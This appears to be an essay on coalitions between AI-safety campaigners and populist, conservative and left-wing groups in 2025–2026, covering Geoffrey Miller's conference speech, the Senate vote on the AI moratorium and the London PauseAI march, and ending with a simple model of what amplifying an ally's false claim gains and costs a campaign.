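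In early September 2025 about 1,200 people registered for the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, an annual meeting for conservatives who put nation, family and religion first. The Trump administration was promoting AI, and several of its senior officials were on the programme. Speakers still attacked the industry, according to *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025), a Verge article reprinted by the Institute for Family Studies. Michael Toscano, who runs a family-policy initiative on technology, said beating China wasn't worth a worse future for one's children, and suggested that conservatives learn from labour unions. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, called AI "a bottomless pit" and didn't want people in Silicon Valley making decisions for Americans. Senator Josh Hawley talked about unemployment.

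Geoffrey Miller, who is not the Joseph Miller of PauseAI, wanted to turn this hostility into support for a worldwide ban. He is a psychology professor, a political conservative and a long-standing effective altruist. In his speech, later published as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), he argued that artificial superintelligence would be ruinous for survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He began with extinction, which he thought much more likely than not. Because he had found many people oddly unconcerned about it, he spent most of his time on what would happen if everyone survived. He predicted that AI tutors would teach children the values of the San Francisco Bay Area, that husbands would no longer be breadwinners, and that families would live on government money. He also said people would prefer AI partners to human ones and worship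 a "sand-god" made of silicon.

He asked for strict laws and treaties, and for a campaign to shame anyone who tried to build such a machine. He called these people "traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". At another session he told an executive from Palantir, a data company that works for the US government, that the AI industry was planning communism based on a universal basic income.

### Translation and pretence

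A speaker translates when she explains a reason she really holds in terms of something her audience values. She pretends when she professes a value or belief she doesn't have. Miller's passage about work is a good example of translation. He thinks superintelligence would leave nobody with a job. He told conservatives how that would affect the dignity of work, and said he would tell liberals how it would affect economic inequality. Both effects would follow from the same event, so a liberal who read the conservative version would find nothing that contradicted the version she had heard. Miller was right in this case when he said in his LessWrong comments, which he writes as geoffreymiller, that using different messages for the two groups "can be done with epistemic and ethical integrity".

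The words "our faith" are closer to pretence. A reader on the EA Forum asked whether Miller really opposed atheism and transhumanism (using technology to change or surpass human nature), and said it would be manipulative to pretend he did. Miller replied that he had considered himself an atheist for several decades and was now an agnostic, because he thought there was a slight chance that we live in a simulation. He did not object to modest genetic selection for health or intelligence, but he did object to people who would be happy for machines to replace humanity. He also thought that atheists in AI safety had been too dismissive of religious people.

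Much of what he said about religion was sincere. But most of his listeners were religious and would have assumed that "our faith" was his faith too. He may have meant the country's religious tradition. If so, he could have said "your faith" and lost very little.

An atheist can honestly tell a church group that their scriptures warn against worshipping things people have made, and that she thinks the warning applies to superintelligence. She can believe both claims without believing in God. But if she hopes gene editing will cure inherited diseases, she can't honestly tell the group that editing genes is an insult to God, even if they would welcome the argument.

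Miller's audience would also have had trouble working out where his argument came from. He named rationalists among the people who had made a "millenarian cult" out of superintelligence. A LessWrong commenter named Kaj objected that listeners would now distrust many of the people who had done the most work on AI safety. Miller answered that he had only said the groups overlapped, and some rationalists do work for AI companies. But his listeners could not have learned from the speech that rationalists had developed much of the case for extinction risk he had just presented, or that he considered himself a rationalist in many ways.

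Miller also told the conference that the more people know about AI, the more likely they think it is to destroy humanity. One reader said this seemed false and pointed to a survey. Another asked why so many experts were then still building AI. Miller changed the claim to people who know about AI *risk*, but a reader replied that people who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to study it. Adapting the argument for conservatives doesn't resolve this objection, because the claim would be just as doubtful in a speech to liberals.

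### The dispute on LessWrong

The argument on LessWrong began when someone posted excerpts from the Verge article, before Miller published his text. One commenter went through the complaints it reported and thought several were widely shared, especially that Silicon Valley shouldn't rule everyone else without being accountable to them. National conservatives also doubted that beating China justified any sacrifice, and they had far more power in Washington than left-wing critics of AI. Another commenter was happy to work with anybody who wanted to stop the development of AGI, whatever their reasons.

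Opponents of the alliance thought the common ground was mostly an illusion. One said almost none of the complaints had any immediate bearing on AI safety. He expected national conservatives to oppose several things he wanted, such as technical safety research and sharing AI's profits with people who lost their jobs. He also didn't expect nationalists, some of whom want the United States to leave the United Nations, to press for an agreement with China to control computing power. A pause that many countries observed would probably require such an agreement.

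A commenter called dr_s added that some of the anger was about chatbots having left-wing opinions. He argued that if a company made a right-wing chatbot, which he thought Musk had already attempted with Grok, these allies would be satisfied and stop campaigning. He also thought Trump's supporters were loyal to Trump above any principle and would drop the issue if he embraced AI. He would have preferred to ally with the Catholic Church, which he trusted to be consistent.

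Miller replied that it was amusing to see people who were proud of their open-mindedness so confident about a talk they hadn't read, at a conference they had never attended. He had a point, because The Verge reported that he had called for "a literal holy war", a phrase that doesn't appear in the text he published, and readers of the excerpts couldn't tell how much he had said about extinction. But dr_s's argument was mainly about the movement, so reading the text wouldn't have answered it. Kaj read the text expecting to approve of it strongly, but came away with objections that the excerpts wouldn't have suggested.

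One commenter disagreed with Miller on a more basic point, and thought the first priority was to give people an accurate understanding of AI's dangers, which meant helping them tell real risks from fake ones. Miller asked what eight billion well-informed people would then do. He said they could vote, but he thought the companies would outspend them and elections were too slow. He wanted to make building superintelligence shameful right away.

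But Miller's listeners will shame the wrong people if they can't tell an attempt to build superintelligence from other uses of AI. Miller told the conference that he advises a company that uses AI to match people who want to marry, and he has nothing against self-driving cars. He agreed that the distinction mattered and wished there were better words for it.

### Leicht's two warnings

Anton Leicht, the commentator who feared that a popular movement would squander experts' credibility, published two relevant essays in 2025. In *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, published in May, he warned AI policy groups against remaking themselves to suit whichever party was in power. After Trump's election, organisations that had spent years recommending strict regulation began talking about American supremacy. Leicht thought that political staff could see what the groups were doing, and that a group that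 tried this and failed would end up worse off, because officials who had once considered it a neutral source of expertise would now think of it as one more political operator.

Courting Republicans this way may also alienate Democrats. Republicans will only believe converts are sincere if they have lost something by converting, and what they lose is usually the trust of Democrats. Leicht thought the most likely result was that opportunists would fail to change Republican policy and still look too right-wing for Democrats to work with.

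His best example was more about arguments than reputations. AI policy groups had talked for months about winning the race with China, partly because it made officials pay attention. The Trump administration then used the same language to justify scrapping Biden-era limits on AI chip exports, which most of those groups wanted to keep. Campaigners who use an argument they don't believe can't control what other people conclude from it.

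Leicht had no objection where the fit was real, as with concern for American workers. Miller was not an opportunist by that standard, since he was already a conservative when he gave the speech. But he presented AI as a project of liberal atheists, and Kaj asked what would stop liberals from deciding they ought to like it. Miller said he didn't want AI safety to belong to either party, but blaming one party's supporters for the danger works against that aim.

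The second essay, Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, appeared on 3 September, the day before Hawley spoke. Leicht argued that simpler causes would take over any mass movement for AI safety. Movements need demands that stay the same for years, but the right demands on AI keep changing. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would already have been out of date. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Members would therefore drift towards jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies, which most of them had cared about more in the first place.

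He also thought that building a movement would make genuine public support look fake. A senator who gets 5,000 angry calls cares mainly because she infers that many more people feel the same way, not because of the 5,000 votes. If she learns that a safety organisation recruited the callers, she can infer much less from their calls, and she may start to doubt the calls that nobody organised.

Leicht preferred small groups with narrow causes, such as young people or artists. He said these groups would do less damage to safety organisations because people wouldn't identify them primarily with AI safety. That advice is risky because if a safety funder pays for an artists' group so that nobody will connect the two, critics who call the group fake will have a good case.

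### The Senate vote

Leicht's own evidence for the value of spontaneous support was a Senate vote on 1 July 2025. The House had passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Senate removed this moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Microsoft, Meta and two White House advisers had wanted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Leicht credited the result to public hostility, voiced by Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, and said that the moratorium's supporters had no good answer because the hostility was plainly real. He added that PauseAI had also campaigned, but on too small a scale compared with Bannon for anyone to blame the outcry on it.

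The vote is good evidence that people with different reasons can win together without pretending to agree. The Markup (2025) reported that the Republicans who broke with their party talked about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that the moratorium would have undone a law to protect children that her legislature had just passed. A pause advocate could have supported all these Republicans and still told anyone who asked that her own concern was extinction.

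The vote is weaker evidence about whether organised support would have failed, since there was no second vote to compare it with. The 99 to 1 margin is also misleading, because the 99 must include nearly every senator who had wanted the moratorium. Most of the late votes therefore came from senators who could see that it had already lost.

Events in the days before the vote support Leicht's worry about capture. According to Inside Privacy, Blackburn had agreed with Senator Ted Cruz to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt certain state laws. Her objections had been about child safety and consumer privacy. If the exemptions had covered those, she could have been satisfied, while states would still have been unable to pass most laws on the dangers that pause advocates care about. The deal collapsed during the all-night session, and she turned against the moratorium again. The coalition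 had nearly lost its best-known Republican senator to an offer that didn't address its other members' concerns.

In *Seductive Salience* (April 2026), Leicht argued that such coalitions are good at stopping things because their members only have to agree on what they dislike. They find it harder to agree on a law. A month earlier, in *Press Play To Continue*, he predicted that safety advocates would be the weakest party in any negotiation over a pause. They might get a halt to building data centres without controls on chip exports, or limits on releasing new models but not on developing them in secret.

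The evidence on this is mixed. The data-centre bill that Sanders introduced the week before Leicht's prediction already included export controls, although negotiators could still drop them. Sanders had also started talking about extinction, so the safety advocates had influenced him at least as much as he had influenced them. On the right, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a letter in May 2026 asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release, which is a real safety policy. The letter also counts against dr_s's prediction, because the signers were pressing Trump to go further than he had, although they hadn't yet had to choose between the policy and Trump.

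But in November's elections the public voted mostly on data centres. Local measures on them went against the industry in 40 of 41 cases, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Those voters may have had many concerns, and a company could address some of those concerns by building elsewhere.

### The charge of astroturf

The May letter came from Humans First, the group in which Alex McCoy had described jobs and data centres as symptoms of unaccountable power. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a veteran of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of the Obama years. Effective altruists had been involved in the group's origins, and the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that this led some of Trump's allies to wonder whether it was "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called it a "censorship power play" by Bay Area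 progressives. Berrien's *Fake MAGA?*, in the Daily Wire, accused the group of posing as conservative while using a left-wing network to organise protests.

This is close to what Leicht had predicted. But the charge didn't depend on Humans First. The previous November, Trump's adviser David Sacks had already dismissed public distrust of AI as the product of a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Fortune, 2025). When a new wave of accusations followed in September 2026, Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, found industry insiders and political groups spreading them, though he agreed that well-funded groups were also spreading warnings about AI. Gage's figures support that last point, since political committees for AI safety and AI populism spent $44.4 million on the 2026 elections, compared with $27.9 million from their opponents in the technology industry.

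Campaigners will therefore face the accusation whatever they do, but they can affect how much damage it does. Sacks's general theory is hard to reconcile with 40 local votes in ten states. But readers can check an article about who founded a particular group, and they will feel deceived if the group had presented itself as the work of ordinary conservatives. If the group's own website says that effective altruists helped to start it and explains why conservatives joined, the article will only repeat what the group has already disclosed.

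The damage to Humans First is hard to measure, because any Republican officials who quietly decided not to return the group's calls would not have made the news. Bannon, at least, was still willing to work with people outside his movement. In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bannon was due to appear at an event with Sanders and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic warning of extinction.

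### Allies one would rather not have

The founder of the group Sapiens First argued for wider alliances in *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* (2026). The founder argued that a populist movement against AI was coming regardless, so safety advocates could only choose whether to help steer it. The founder wrote that "ideological discomfort is essential for a broad coalition" and gave the example of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, who worked with white supremacists against Vladimir Putin.

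The first part of this is a good answer to Leicht. He advised safety organisations not to build a movement, but they can't prevent one, and if they stay away, the people who remain will write its demands. The example is weaker, because Navalny died in prison in 2024 with Putin still in power, so it can't show that such alliances succeed. He also made his own videos attacking migrants, which went further than sharing a platform with nationalists. In 2021 Amnesty International stopped calling him a prisoner of conscience for several months because of things he had said years before. If anything, his case suggests that people forgive an alliance more easily than things said to fit into it.

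A LessWrong commenter had offered a better precedent, the American alliance with the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The commenter wrote that when someone sincerely offers to help save the world, "you hold your nose and shake their hand". Roosevelt could ally with the Soviet Union without claiming to be a communist.

Shared slogans make it easy to blur this line. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Bannon, Sanders, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader were all "fighting for the same thing". They had endorsed a declaration with headings such as "Keeping Humans In Charge". To a pause advocate, that means people must be able to switch off a machine. Bannon may mean that Americans, and not a few executives in California, should decide what the machine does. He might be satisfied with a company that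 obeyed elected officials while building superintelligence, even if that company terrified the pause advocate. Both can sign the declaration, but each should be ready to say which meaning they intend.

A writer on the EA Forum also hoped for a movement that would engage everyone, but he had "zero interest in pretending to be conservative" and did not want conservatives to have to pretend to be left-wing. He proposed that each group campaign for what it believed and support the others without trying to coordinate. Pause advocates who march with left-leaning groups, as PauseAI did in London, could do the same.

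A secular advocate invited to speak at a conservative church doesn't need to learn religious vocabulary. She can ask a religious friend who shares her fear of superintelligence to go instead. If she has no such friend, she can go herself, say that she isn't a believer, and explain what she thinks superintelligence would do to the things the congregation cares about. Some people may stop listening when they hear she isn't a believer, but the rest won't feel tricked if they look her up afterwards.

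## The London march of PauseAI and Pull the Plug

On 28 February 2026, two groups with different worries about AI marched through London together without pretending to agree. PauseAI UK wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most capable systems. Pull the Plug, then a few months old, campaigns mainly against harm AI is already doing. They led a crowd from OpenAI's London office past those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, and finished with vegan food and a public discussion.

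### Two demands and many complaints

According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Frieda Lurken, who helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former story editor for films, set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. The group wants the British government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people hear from experts and then settle a question of policy. In February, Pull the Plug complained on its website about lost jobs, copied art, discrimination and teenagers who confide in chatbots. It also mentioned that experts fear AI could "go rogue" once essential infrastructure depends on it. But the group said it was not pulling the plug on AI, only on the handful of billionaires who make the decisions.

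PauseAI demanded that the head of every AI company publicly support a "pause in principle", a promise to stop if all the others stopped too and independent auditors checked that they had. PauseAI told people who signed up that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already agreed, which left two of the three biggest companies. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), one marcher recalled Hassabis's exact words as "I think so" and would have liked a firmer answer.

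The speeches were as varied as the groups. PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk, and one of them, Irina Tavera, warned about autonomous weapons. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies with their jobs, data and children, and got a loud "no" each time. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, by someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone but otherwise likes AI, calls most of the speeches "frankly dumb". One speaker complained that nuclear reactors would power new data centres, which the piece doesn't treat as a bad thing.

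Transformer reported that marchers frequently named data centres and water use among their concerns, though nobody counted how many did. The article doesn't record what they said about water, so we can't tell how many were mistaken, and someone who worries about a local supply in a heatwave may well be right. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) describes one such conversation in more detail. A passer-by asked the writer, a volunteer, about her biggest fears. She thought first of warfare and surveillance, but those were hard to explain to a stranger in the street, so she began with the energy and water that data centres need. Her emphasis was selective but fairly harmless, because she does worry about nature and went on to tell him about some of her other fears.

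She also wrote that she had marched with "thousands" of people. Transformer put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, and PauseAI (2026) said "more than 300" in its press release. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the discussion afterwards. PauseAI's previous London protest drew a few dozen people.

It is unclear how many of the 300 marchers came to support a pause. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review by the branch's director, Joseph Miller, said the two groups had turned out in equal numbers. A commenter under the marcher's account guessed that Pull the Plug had brought three times as many people as PauseAI. Miller also cited the march as evidence that attendance at PauseAI's protests was doubling about every seven months. A reader objected that he had included Pull the Plug's supporters, and that only about 150 people had come for a pause. Miller agreed that the objection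 was basically valid, but he thought 150 was a little low because many people had come for both groups.

### What separate branding solved

Before the march, Miller told effective altruists about it in *Joseph Miller's quick takes*, a thread on the EA Forum. He said Pull the Plug's organisers were sincere and good to work with, but he kept the two brands distinct, with a separate sign-up page and separate demands, so that PauseAI's message would stay focused on the risks of future AI.

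The two sign-up pages emphasized different concerns. PauseAI's page introduced its demand with scientists' warnings that AI could cause human extinction. The other, *March Against The Machines*, began with how AI was changing the way people in Britain work, write, think and talk to each other. PauseAI's press release described each partner's aims separately. Two days after the march, the coalition asked the government for both binding assemblies and a global pause, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026).

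These safeguards deal well with one honesty problem, concealment of motive. Anyone who signed up through PauseAI's page knew what its organisers feared and wanted. A journalist who read the press release could not have mistaken PauseAI for an environmental group. Nobody in PauseAI had to claim an interest in citizens' assemblies, and Maxime Fournes, who runs its global organisation, told the crowd, "We do not agree on everything."

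Pull the Plug disclosed less about itself. Several people on LessWrong complained that its website named no organisers, and one of them learned who the founders were from Transformer's article. By the autumn, Pull the Plug's *About Us* gave team members' first names, with cartoon portraits. It still said that "a small group of ordinary people" had set the group up, although one founder had also co-founded Extinction Rebellion. PauseAI could have fixed this by naming the founders in its own press release.

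Branding also distinguishes the groups less clearly at a march than on paper. The marcher estimated that half the placards were PauseAI's and a third were Pull the Plug's. The marcher happily joined in with "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!" and kept quiet during "Stop the slop!", but a bystander can't tell which marchers are staying silent. The marcher worried about having added to the numbers at what journalists might report as a protest against billionaires, and would probably not attend another march that PauseAI organised with a group the marcher disliked.

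A separate logo also does nothing about a false statement by another group's speaker. The Pentagon and Anthropic had been in a public dispute that week, and on the morning of the march Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, had declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to the marcher, someone at the protest nevertheless said that Anthropic had given in to the Pentagon's demands. Hegseth would have had little reason to punish a company that had just given in. The protesters whom Transformer asked about the dispute hadn't been following it, so many in the crowd could not have spotted the mistake. The marcher doesn't mention anyone correcting it.

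PauseAI's organisers follow AI news closely, so they were more like the hydrologist at the data-centre rally than a stranger in the crowd. If they noticed the mistake, they had an awkward choice, because correcting it would have meant defending an AI company to people who had come to protest against AI companies. The host could still have said, before introducing the next speaker, "A quick correction: Anthropic hasn't given in to the Pentagon. We still want it to stop." Partners could agree before a march that either group may make such corrections, so that they're routine and nobody takes them for attacks.

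Pull the Plug would need the same right. In PauseAI's press release, Miller claimed a "scientific consensus" that superintelligent systems could have catastrophic consequences. Bender and her co-authors don't share that view, and some of Pull the Plug's supporters may agree with them.

The inflated attendance figure was easier to deal with. PauseAI had already published a much lower number under its own name, so anyone could find the right figure and PauseAI never had to rebuke Extinction Rebellion. Pause advocates could handle claims about water the same way, by publishing an accurate page on the subject before they march with people who care about it.

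PauseAI's members did argue among themselves about tone. The crowd had chanted "Techbros, back in the basement!", and the marcher felt included in the insult. Afterwards, members of PauseAI UK's group chat debated at length whether "techbro" was a useful word, and one participant thought those against it had won. It is easier for members to give up a rude word of their own than to tell a partner that its speaker was wrong.

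### One slogan with several meanings

A reader on LessWrong questioned Miller's remark that most people in AI safety favour broad coalitions in theory. The reader and many others worried that conflationary alliances would backfire, and thought this was already happening to some extent in the Trump administration.

The term "conflationary alliance" comes from Critch (2023), in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*. Critch had interviewed people, mostly while he was a doctoral student, about what they meant by "consciousness", and their definitions differed far more than they realised. Each person used the word for whatever inner experience they valued for its own sake, so they could all agree that consciousness was morally valuable while talking about different things. A conflationary alliance is one that forms by conflating terminology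 in this way. The Alignment Forum's *Conflationary Alliances*, a page that introduces his posts on the subject, gives the example of justice. People have different notions of it but agree that something called justice is very good, so they team up to fight for it. Such an alliance is under constant strain, because anyone who clarifies the word may break it up.

By this definition the London coalition was less conflationary than the reader feared, since each group had put its own demand in writing. But the speeches and slogans blurred the difference between the demands. After telling the crowd that they disagreed, Fournes said, "We've all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down." Pull the Plug had instead asked for assemblies to decide, and an assembly might decide to speed up.

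Even people who used the same words meant different things by them. Extinction Rebellion's volunteer wrote that the marchers were asking for a pause, meaning one long enough for people to decide together what to build. PauseAI wants a pause that lasts until somebody knows how to build powerful AI safely, which could take decades. She also wrote of "a loss of control", but she was describing systems introduced into schools and workplaces before anyone has asked for them, while PauseAI uses the phrase for machines that nobody can switch off. If the government stopped approving data centres for six months while an assembly met, that might be enough of a pause for her, but it would give PauseAI almost nothing it wants.

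The only direct reply to the reader's worry was anecdotal. Most people the commenter had talked to thought that other concerns about AI could act as a "force multiplier on shared policy goals". That may be true where the goals are shared, but in London the nearest thing to a shared goal was a statement with two demands. PauseAI US, which is independent of the British branch, is stricter. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer in late 2025 that it welcomed people with any concern about AI, provided they agreed with its proposed solutions. Pull the Plug would not have met that condition, and without the group the London march would have been about half the size, if Miller's estimate is right.

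### Whether drastic policies need an informed public

A second LessWrong commenter raised an objection that would stand even if every speaker at the march told the truth. The commenter thought the main task was to make people understand four things:

- Models keep getting more capable.
- The companies are literally trying to build something more capable than any human, and to have AI improve itself.
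- Nobody has a reliable science of controlling such a system.
- Companies and countries are competing, so a slowdown requires international agreement.

People tend to hear all this and picture a better chatbot, and the commenter had noticed employees of the AI companies doing the same. Talk of present harms unrelated to the control problem therefore seemed to the commenter more of a distraction than a help.

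The commenter would have felt differently about a useful, politically feasible policy that only needed a bigger coalition. But the commenter thought the policies that would help much are drastic, such as forbidding private individuals to own more than eight GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, or negotiating an international pause with China. Politicians won't seriously consider such measures unless the people who have to accept them have a roughly accurate picture of the danger.

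The campaign against nuclear testing gives this argument some support. In the late 1950s many people wanted testing to end because radioactive fallout was getting into milk. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, which dealt with most of the fallout, but governments went on testing underground and the arms race continued. Fear of a nearby harm got the campaigners a real first step, and later nuclear agreements followed, but it didn't get them disarmament.

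A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied to the marcher that the march was for the general public and journalists, most of whom have hardly thought about superintelligence and look for reasons not to. The volunteer thought sharing the protest had brought in more people and diluted the message very little, and that worries about losing power to AI lead naturally to worries about extinction. Miller likewise described the risks in *One year of PauseAI UK* as a single spectrum, with lost jobs and autonomous weapons as steps towards extinction.

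How well this works depends on the harm. Someone frightened by weapons that choose their own targets is already thinking about machines that people can't control, which fits the effect of the warfare message in the British trial. Concern about water use has no such connection, because learning about cooling towers doesn't help a person understand why a machine might resist being switched off.

The other answer is that PauseAI also campaigns for less drastic policies. It had just launched a campaign for an AI liability bill, which would make developers pay for some of the damage their systems do. Miller called it the most useful law Britain could realistically pass in the short term and was assembling a coalition for it. The commenter would have accepted a coalition for this sort of policy. An illustrator and a safety researcher can both support it for their own reasons, without agreeing about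 superintelligence. They would need to agree to support a treaty with China, because otherwise the illustrator might reasonably wonder why her government was using its goodwill in Beijing on a problem that a copyright law could solve. So a pause advocate can march for liability with almost anyone, but should expect to explain much more to allies when marching for a treaty.

### The quarrel over assemblies

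LessWrong readers also disagreed about Pull the Plug's own demand for binding assemblies. One thought they would probably be a disaster, because so much of the public is misinformed about vaccines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Another replied that an assembly differs from an opinion poll because organisers select a small number of people and pay them for their time, so the members can study the subject in depth and hear from experts. This reader understood that the process produced reasonable policy. Neither gave examples. But the second reader identified the right difference, since the first reader's evidence was about people who had not studied the subject. A pause advocate who endorses the demand should do so sincerely, and be prepared for an assembly to hear all the evidence and vote against a pause.

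The discussion after the march was only loosely an assembly, because everyone in the room had come from a protest. But people could contradict one another more easily than at a rally. At the marcher's table, three people worried mostly about extinction and three about other things, and their summary put extinction at the top of a long list. People at another table reported agreeing on only one thing, that people should be able to hide the AI button in apps such as WhatsApp.

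### One demand in San Francisco

The organisers of Stop the AI Race, a march in San Francisco in spring 2026, kept to a single demand. They asked the heads of AI companies to say that they wanted to stop and would do so if governments could solve the coordination problem. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* reports that roughly 150 people came and that most seemed to think AI was quite likely to go rogue and kill everyone. With a crowd like that, organisers have few errors by allies to correct. But almost everyone had come because they knew someone who was going. When the marchers gathered in a park afterwards, the people already lounging there far outnumbered them.

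Supporters of a march planned for 11 July expected a more mixed crowd. *You Should Come to The AI Protest* invited effective altruists and rationalists, including employees of the companies on the route. It said some marchers would care about data centres' water use, some would never use AI, and some would shout things at OpenAI that the reader might not endorse. The march itself was for a conditional pause, because of catastrophic risks, the loss of human influence and the prospect that human labour would become worthless. One commenter was glad to take part because joining meant supporting that demand, not sharing the values of every organisation involved.

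This was better than London in one respect, because with a single demand, onlookers can tell what each marcher is asking for, whatever else the marcher believes. But the post prepared only the effective altruists for meeting people who worry about water. Its author hoped that conversation on the march would prepare the others, and wrote, "If you stay home to avoid the noise, the noise is all that's left." That is a good reason to go, as long as those who go are willing to correct somebody next to them who gets the water figures wrong.

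### Separate marches by the end of the year

The London partners did not march together again in the big demonstrations of late 2026. Interest in PauseAI grew suddenly in September, after Coxon's warning and news of AI agents hacking companies. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up within days. On 21 November PauseAI UK held its own demonstration, the March Against AI Extinction. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, reported that hundreds of people walked from the BBC to Downing Street, one with a placard that read "The stupidest way to die". Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put the number at around 1,000.

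Two weeks later, on 5 December, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people between the same two places. They reused the name of February's joint march, the March Against the Machines. Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* advertised it with complaints about surveillance, misinformation, stolen copyright and "massive damage to the environment", but left out the worry about rogue AI that had been on the group's website in February. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* offered marchers a place in a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. Religious environmentalists also joined, as Green Christian's *March Against The Machines* (2026) shows.

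So the coalition lasted for one large march. Neither group explained in its announcement why they had separated, and there is no sign of a quarrel in either one. Parting was easy because the groups had separate brands and sign-up pages, so each kept its own supporters. PauseAI also needed a partner less by then. Its November march was perhaps three times the size of the joint one, although in 2024 Miller had expected marches limited to well-informed people to be small. The November turnout shows that a march with "extinction" in its name can draw more people than a coalition, but it doesn't prove that his case for alliances was wrong, because the September news probably brought in most of the marchers.

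Because PauseAI marched alone, its organisers didn't have to stand by while a partner's speaker said something false. But they also had no host on the platform on 5 December who could correct a false claim. Many Londoners must have seen two crowds march from the BBC to Downing Street a fortnight apart, both protesting about AI, and assumed they were the same people.

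## What a false claim gains and costs a campaign

When a speaker from one group of marchers says something false, onlookers who can't tell that group from another may blame both, or may think better of both if the claim is well received. A campaigner deciding whether to pass on an ally's claim has to weigh the possible blame against the possible goodwill.

### A simple model

As an illustration, suppose that amplifying a false claim gains a campaign *g* points of public support. With probability *p*, someone exposes the claim before the decision the campaign wants to influence, such as a vote on a moratorium, and the campaign loses *L* points. The expected change in support is *g* − *pL*, so amplifying the claim increases expected support only if *p* is less than *g*/*L*.

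If *g* is 6 and *L* is 10, the break-even value of *p* is 0.6. A campaigner who thinks there is a 50% chance of exposure would expect to gain one point. But if exposure also discredits allied groups, raising the total loss to 30 points, the break-even value falls to 0.2, and at the same 50% chance she should expect to lose nine points.

Short timelines make amplification look better because they leave less time for anyone to expose the claim. Suppose there is a 10% chance of exposure in any given month:

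| Time until the decision | *p* | Expected change if *L* = 10 | Expected change if *L* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.10 | +5.0 | +3.0 |
| 3 months | 0.27 | +3.3 | −2.1 |
| 12 months | 0.72 | −1.2 | −15.5 |
| 24 months | 0.92 | −3.2 | −21.6 |

If exposure hurts only the group that spread the claim, amplifying the claim does more good than harm when the decision is less than about nine months away. If exposure hurts allies too, the limit is about two months. So people who expect dangerous AI very soon have a coherent reason to worry less about exposure. But a pause has to survive after the vote, so *p* should cover that period too. Opponents also look harder for mistakes as a vote approaches, so a constant 10% is too low in the months that matter most.

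One group can gain from a false claim while the field loses. Suppose that *p* is 0.4, and that the loss of 30 consists of 10 points for the group that spread the claim and 20 for its allies. On average, the group gains two points and its allies lose eight, a net loss of six. If five groups each amplify a different false claim under the same assumptions, each gains an average of two points from its own claim and loses eight through the other four. The chance that nobody exposes any of the five claims is only about 8%.

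Some losses wouldn't show up in a poll. If Leicht is right that officials discount support they think is manufactured, officials may also start to ignore sincere callers. A LessWrong commenter worried that political work tempts people to exaggerate or lie for power, and that this would put off many of the people with the most integrity.

People who treat honesty as a rule refuse to weigh what a false claim gains against what it costs. One reason, which Yudkowsky gives, is that a person who stands to benefit is a poor judge of whether the end justifies the means. Another is that this weighing stops working once the audience knows a campaigner does it, because listeners will then doubt her true statements along with the false ones.

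Others would object even if *p* were zero. The model includes only the number of supporters, so it leaves out the resident who sells her house because she believes the taps will run dry. It also implies that the best false claim is one that nobody ever discovers, which most people would find a repellent aim. But if a lie would gain six points and nobody would ever find out, someone who refuses to tell it gives up those six points. She should admit this instead of insisting that honesty always wins.

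### What repetition adds

The research most relevant to *g* concerns the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before. In a typical experiment, people read some statements and later judge a mix of those and new ones. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early study that included the claim that in Malaysia, a man jailed for drunkenness takes his wife with him. When participants judged statements again two and four weeks later, they rated those they had seen before as more valid than new ones, whether the statements were true or false.

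Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. This means a random rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a random rating of a new one roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. For headlines, which are closer to what a campaign posts, the effect was only 0.17 standard deviations, or about 55% of the time.

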